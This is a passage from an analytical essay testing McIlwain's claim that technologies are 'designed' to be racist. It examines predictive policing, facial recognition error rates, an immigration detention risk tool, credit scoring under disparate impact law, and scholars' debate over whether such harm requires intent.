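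That is a fair objection to the 2021 analysis. The Markup partly answered it in 2023, when it compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the police there. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half a percent. Plainfield is one small city, and a patrol could prevent a crime that the software predicted, but such a low rate makes it hard to defend the extra police attention as a service to victims.

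By then many customers had left. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in the spring of 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. The company changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023.

### The law in 2025 and 2026

The practice has continued since the company closed. No federal statute in the United States bans it, and the rules vary from city to city. Joh (2025) argues in the Columbia Law Review that police departments are running uncontrolled experiments on people, often in poor communities of color, without the ethical safeguards that researchers must observe. The crime commission's task force had raised similar concerns when it asked for controlled trials and warned against unethical actions "merely for the sake of the experiment".

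Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human judgment that rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban also generally does not cover predictions about places, so it would not have stopped PredPol.

Britain has no such ban and is expanding its use of predictive policing. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International found that almost three quarters of the country's police forces had used predictive systems, 32 of them to predict where crime would happen and 11 to assess individuals. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was developing a tool to identify people likely to kill, which the ministry said was only for research. That August the government announced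 £4 million for an interactive map, due by 2030, to predict where crime will occur.

### Pandemic tools and protesters

McIlwain also predicted that police would use the tools of the pandemic against Black protesters. Police did obtain contact-tracing data, though the best-documented cases happened outside the United States and did not involve protests. Singapore's government had told the public that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case. After an outcry, parliament limited such use to seven kinds of serious crime. In Mainz, Germany, police investigating a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant in November 2021 obtained data from the Luca check-in app and contacted 21 possible witnesses. The law forbade this, and prosecutors apologized.

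In May 2020, before the essay appeared, the Associated Press reported that health officials in at least two thirds of U.S. states were giving the police and other emergency workers the addresses of people with the coronavirus. Officials wanted to protect responders from infection, but civil rights advocates feared that Black and Hispanic residents would avoid testing as a result.

On 30 May, four days before MIT Technology Review published the essay, Minnesota's public safety commissioner, John Harrington, compared the investigation of arrested protesters to contact tracing, meaning that investigators were looking into whom the protesters associated with. He did not say that investigators were using health records, and no evidence has emerged that they did, but the comparison alone was enough to worry people whose trust health officials needed.

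The surveillance that did take place relied on other tools. Customs and Border Protection flew a Predator drone over Minneapolis on 29 May. City police obtained a warrant ordering Google to hand over data on phones near a store where someone had started the vandalism, which could include bystanders' phones. Six federal agencies later told government auditors that they had used face recognition on images of that summer's unrest. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that Operation Safety Net, which Minnesota agencies had set up for the trial of Floyd's killer, had kept photographs and personal details of journalists and protesters. McIlwain was right to expect surveillance of the protests, but the police already had the tools for it and did not need the health apps.

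## What "designed that way" means in the debate on algorithmic bias

McIlwain gives each present-day example a single sentence, but people can still test the systems involved. His sentence about face recognition could describe either software that searches for people by skin tone or software that makes more mistakes on darker faces.

### Searching by skin tone

IBM's video software fits McIlwain's phrase "target criminal suspects on the basis of skin color" better than any other documented product. Privacy International's *US police secretly trial IBM software that includes skin tone search functions* dates the version with this feature to between 2012 and 2016. The software found people who matched a description but did not identify them, so it was not strictly face recognition. McIlwain probably still had it in mind, since at a 2021 Computer History Museum panel he cited IBM's secret work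 with New York police footage as a case of face recognition.

IBM's video analytics software is a clear case of built-in selection, but intended harm is harder to establish. Witnesses describe suspects by their appearance, and campus police at California State University, Northridge, found the software helpful in investigations. But a search for a "dark-skinned man" would also return a great many innocent people. According to Type Investigations' *IBM withdraws video analytics surveillance product following media scrutiny* (2019), IBM had withdrawn the product by July 2019. McIlwain wrote the essay almost a year later.

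### Mistakes on darker faces

A face recognition system gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a cutoff. It can miss a true match (a false negative) or match two different people (a false positive). False positives lead police to the wrong person, and their rate also differs more by race than the rate of false negatives.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests face recognition systems. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the results. The error rate on good frontal photographs fell by two thirds between 2020 and 2025. But among the ten best systems, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The best system wrongly matched about one in 15,000 pairs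 of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65.

Nobody knows how large the racial gap is in police work. NIST uses country of origin as a stand-in for race, and a mislabeled photograph can look like a false match. The chief scientist of one leading company told the FAS researchers that the gap in practice is about 1.5 to 1. But NIST tests with much clearer pictures than security cameras produce, and there is some evidence that the gap grows as recognition gets harder.

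The Security Industry Association, a trade body, argues in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that bias cannot be inherent in the technology. It points out that NIST found six suppliers whose search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. That finding is compatible with the 23-fold gap, which comes from comparing photographs two at a time. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some programs search a database differently and need separate tests.

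Small error rates add up in programs that search by making many paired comparisons. Suppose a system wrongly matches one pair in a million, and police compare a suspect's photograph with 100,000 mugshots of other people from the same group. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 10 percent. For a group whose error rate is 23 times as high, the chance is about 90 percent.

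Equal error rates would not guarantee equal outcomes. If the database held only 20,000 mugshots from another group, a search for a suspect from that group would produce a false match about 2 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. A police force that has arrested Black people more readily will therefore get more false matches among Black people, even if its algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

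Built-in selection only loosely fits facial recognition errors. The technology does not sort people by race, but it puts more people of one race under false suspicion, and nobody has shown that a company intended this. By March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests involving facial recognition had been documented in the United States, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a system matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and police steered the victim toward identifying him.

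Police practice has not kept up with face recognition software. McConvey (2026) reported in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as probable cause. In Britain, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In the United States, Maryland limits police use of face recognition to certain serious crimes, and Montana and Utah require a warrant.

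### Immigration risk scores

The immigration agency's risk tool scores people in detention on how dangerous they are and how likely they are to abscond. In 2018 Reuters reported that the agency had altered the tool in 2017 so that it could no longer recommend release. This is an example of problem framing, because the agency no longer wanted to use the tool to identify who could safely go home. Better data or a fairer formula could not have produced a recommendation to release anyone. Because most people in detention were Latino, the change did not need a racial variable to affect mainly Latino people.

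McIlwain's phrase about identifying people "as illegal immigrants" comes closer to describing Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to scan a person's face and search government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes agents using it in a Minnesota campaign that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests. Agents don't know a person's status when they first meet them, so they also scanned citizens. Gurmu and colleagues accuse the agents of racial profiling. If the accusation is right, agents do much of the selection before they open the app.

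Gurmu and colleagues call racial bias "a design element" of face recognition, which sounds much like McIlwain's title. Their evidence is that developers train the systems on data in which more than 80 percent of the people are light-skinned. That is a serious fault, but it suggests neglect more than intent.

### Credit scores and disparate impact

American law bars lenders from using race to decide whom to lend to, and credit scores leave it out. But the scores use debts and payment history, which depend partly on how much money a family has to fall back on. In a 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Reserve ranked scores from 0 to 100 and found an average of about 54 for white people and 26 for Black people. It also found that the scores predicted default within each group and that most of the factors used to calculate them were not merely substitutes for race. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021),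 by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, found that scores are also less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, largely because their credit records contain less information, and a new formula cannot supply what is missing.

Built-in selection is the best description here, and American law has had a way to deal with it. Disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, means treating people differently because of their race, even without malice. Disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms one group without a good enough reason.

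Suppose a lender's minimum score admits 80 of every 100 white applicants and 50 of every 100 Black applicants. The lender applies the same rule to everyone, so there is no disparate treatment. In a disparate impact case, the lender would have to show that the rule serves a legitimate business need. The applicants could still win by showing that another rule would serve that need equally well with less harm, such as one that also counted rent payments and admitted 60 of every 100 Black applicants.

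The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has abandoned this test. Under its new rule, in force since 21 July 2026, the act does not cover disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau had never before taken this position in the act's roughly 50-year history, and that most of the about 64,500 public comments opposed it. Even before the rule took effect, the bureau had told Congress that it was looking only for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

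The courts may still reverse the change. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the groups representing them. The rule also does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under that law. New Jersey has its own disparate impact rule. Lenders object that it pushes them toward decisions based on race, which federal law forbids, as *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports. This is a real problem for lenders who try to even out results by group, but less so for those who simply find a better predictor.

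Brown quotes Robert Bartlett, who led the mortgage study that McIlwain took to Congress, as saying that the designers of the pricing algorithms were presumably "unaware of the racial consequence" of pursuing profit so single-mindedly. If he is right, the CFPB's current reading of the act does not cover the harm he measured, because the bureau now looks only for intent. Intent is also the hardest thing to show in most of McIlwain's examples.

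### Repairing the tool or changing the task

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, makes the best case for repair. A manager who turns down a Black applicant can give a reason that nobody can check, and may even believe it. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the data, the outcome its makers told it to predict and the inputs they allowed, and can also change one input and run it again. The paper argues that this can make discrimination easier to detect and correct in algorithms than in people, provided the law requires organizations to keep the records and open them to inspection.

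Evidence from face recognition partly supports them. NIST measures false positives by comparing more than a billion pairs of photographs, far more than a detective could be tested on. People also recognize faces of their own race better than faces of other races, so removing the software would not remove the bias. Some companies have substantially narrowed their racial gaps within two or three years of their first NIST results, though other companies' gaps have grown.

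McIlwain argues that none of this helps if people have given the tool the wrong task. At the Computer History Museum he said, "Fixing a line of code or a new app is not a fix." The dispute is narrower than that sentence suggests, because Kleinberg and his coauthors also count the choice of outcome as one way discrimination gets in.

Mullainathan helped document such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), with Ziad Obermeyer and two others. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and it ranked them by the predicted cost of their treatment. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave them lower priority, even though it predicted costs well. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients chosen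 for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This was the sort of audit that Kleinberg and his coauthors recommend, and the remedy was to change what the algorithm predicted.

The two sides disagree mainly about tasks that the owner does not want to change. The Chinese government has used face recognition to watch the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and a more accurate system would only help it watch them better. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, takes a similar view of American police and calls the technology too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". Better accuracy can even increase the number of mistakes by encouraging wider use. If a company halves its system's error rate and police then run three times as many searches, they get one and a half times as many errors.

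McIlwain is right that an accurate tool can do harm, but wrong to dismiss repairs. FAS recommends software that warns users when a photograph is too poor to search. A few lines of code that rejected the picture of the hooded man might have spared Gatlin 17 months in jail. Facial recognition also helped police in New Delhi identify almost 3,000 missing children, and few people would want to redefine that task.

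### Winner, Benjamin and the question of intent

The idea that people build politics into technology is older than the debate about algorithms. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner retold a story that the New York planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black people who relied on buses to reach the beach. If the story is true, Moses intended the harm. Bernward Joerges, a German sociologist, later objected that the rules already barred buses from the parkways, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them out. McIlwain's account of Simulmatics has a similar weakness, because its most memorable part is the hardest to document.

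Winner also made his point with a tomato-harvesting machine, which is a better parallel to McIlwain's argument than the bridges are. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which suited large farms. By Winner's account, it put thousands of growers out of business and eliminated some 32,000 jobs, although nobody had plotted against the growers or workers. The researchers had defined the problem around the interests of big growers.

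Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, applies a similar idea to race. In the Truthout interview *Black Communities Are Already Living in a Tech Dystopia*, she describes forms of racism "that don't rely on malicious intent", though she adds that intent is often present too. One example in her book *Race After Technology* is a soap dispenser that does not respond to dark skin. Its infrared sensor needs light to bounce back from the hand, and darker skin absorbs more of it. That explains the failure, but not why the makers chose this sensor or why nobody noticed the fault in testing.

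*The Racist Roots of New Technology*, The Nation's review of the book, quotes the linguist John McWhorter: "No one at Google giggled while intentionally programming its software to mislabel black people." McWhorter was objecting to the idea of discriminatory design in general, not to McIlwain's essay, but his objection applies to the essay's title. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who sat on the museum panel with McIlwain, partly agrees. She said that racists do sometimes build racist systems on purpose, but that more often engineers are just not thinking about racial equity.

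Benjamin can accept McWhorter's point without weakening her argument, since she does not claim that anyone was deliberately racist. McIlwain's argument about framing is also compatible with it, but his title is not, because it suggests intent. His present-day examples do not support that suggestion, except for the skin-tone search, where IBM at least meant to sort people by color.

### How to judge a framing

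McIlwain tells readers not to conflate crime or disease with Black and brown people, but he doesn't explain how to tell whether they have done so. Almost everyone who commissions software would say that the problem is burglary or unpaid loans, not Black people.

In his talk at EmTech MIT, McIlwain went further and proposed that technologists study the history of racial discrimination in the field they are working in, ask different questions of their machines, and avoid making people the problem. Only the first proposal is specific enough to act on without more guidance. For example, a designer of mortgage software who knew how lenders had exploited Black borrowers would have reason to check whether maximizing the price would exploit them again. In the abstract of his lecture at Microsoft, he acknowledges that people who want fairer technology have "fewer answers than we do questions", and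 he also turns to history for a starting point.

McIlwain's example of a company that follows the proposals was Parity, a startup that helps organizations reduce bias in their algorithms. This is the repair work he dismisses in his remark about lines of code. In 2021 he also co-wrote a study of racial discrimination in New York City advertisements for college scholarships. In practice he seems to accept audits as long as somebody also questions the system's purpose.

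Benjamin suggests reframing the task by predicting how schools, hospitals and police forces create risk, instead of which individuals are risky. A simpler check would be to ask what a system would do if it never made a mistake. A perfect skin-tone search would still pick people out by skin color, and a perfect detention tool that could not recommend release would still keep everyone detained, whereas a perfect search for missing children would find them. The check works less well for credit, because people disagree about whether a lender should be held responsible for a wealth gap it did not create.

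### The essay's reception

The essay has had a modest reception, mostly among teachers and general readers. A teaching website hosts a full copy, the Benton Institute, which follows communications policy, ran its opening in a news digest, and TechTarget summarized it for the software trade. Microsoft's page for a lecture by McIlwain lists the essay as learning material, and the Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies, which he founded, includes it in its library. Because of his ties to both, neither listing is evidence of independent interest.

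*Black Software* is a better source for scholars because it gives the history at length. Birhane and colleagues drew on McIlwain's account of Kansas City and cite the book rather than the essay. Citations of the essay are hard to find, as one might expect for a short magazine piece without references.

IBM and Amazon announced their retreats from face recognition within about a week of the essay's publication, but the timing alone does not show that the essay influenced them. TechTarget's article covers both the essay and the companies' decisions without claiming that one influenced the other. The companies were already under pressure from the protests and from a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that IBM's software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph had an error rate 34 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.
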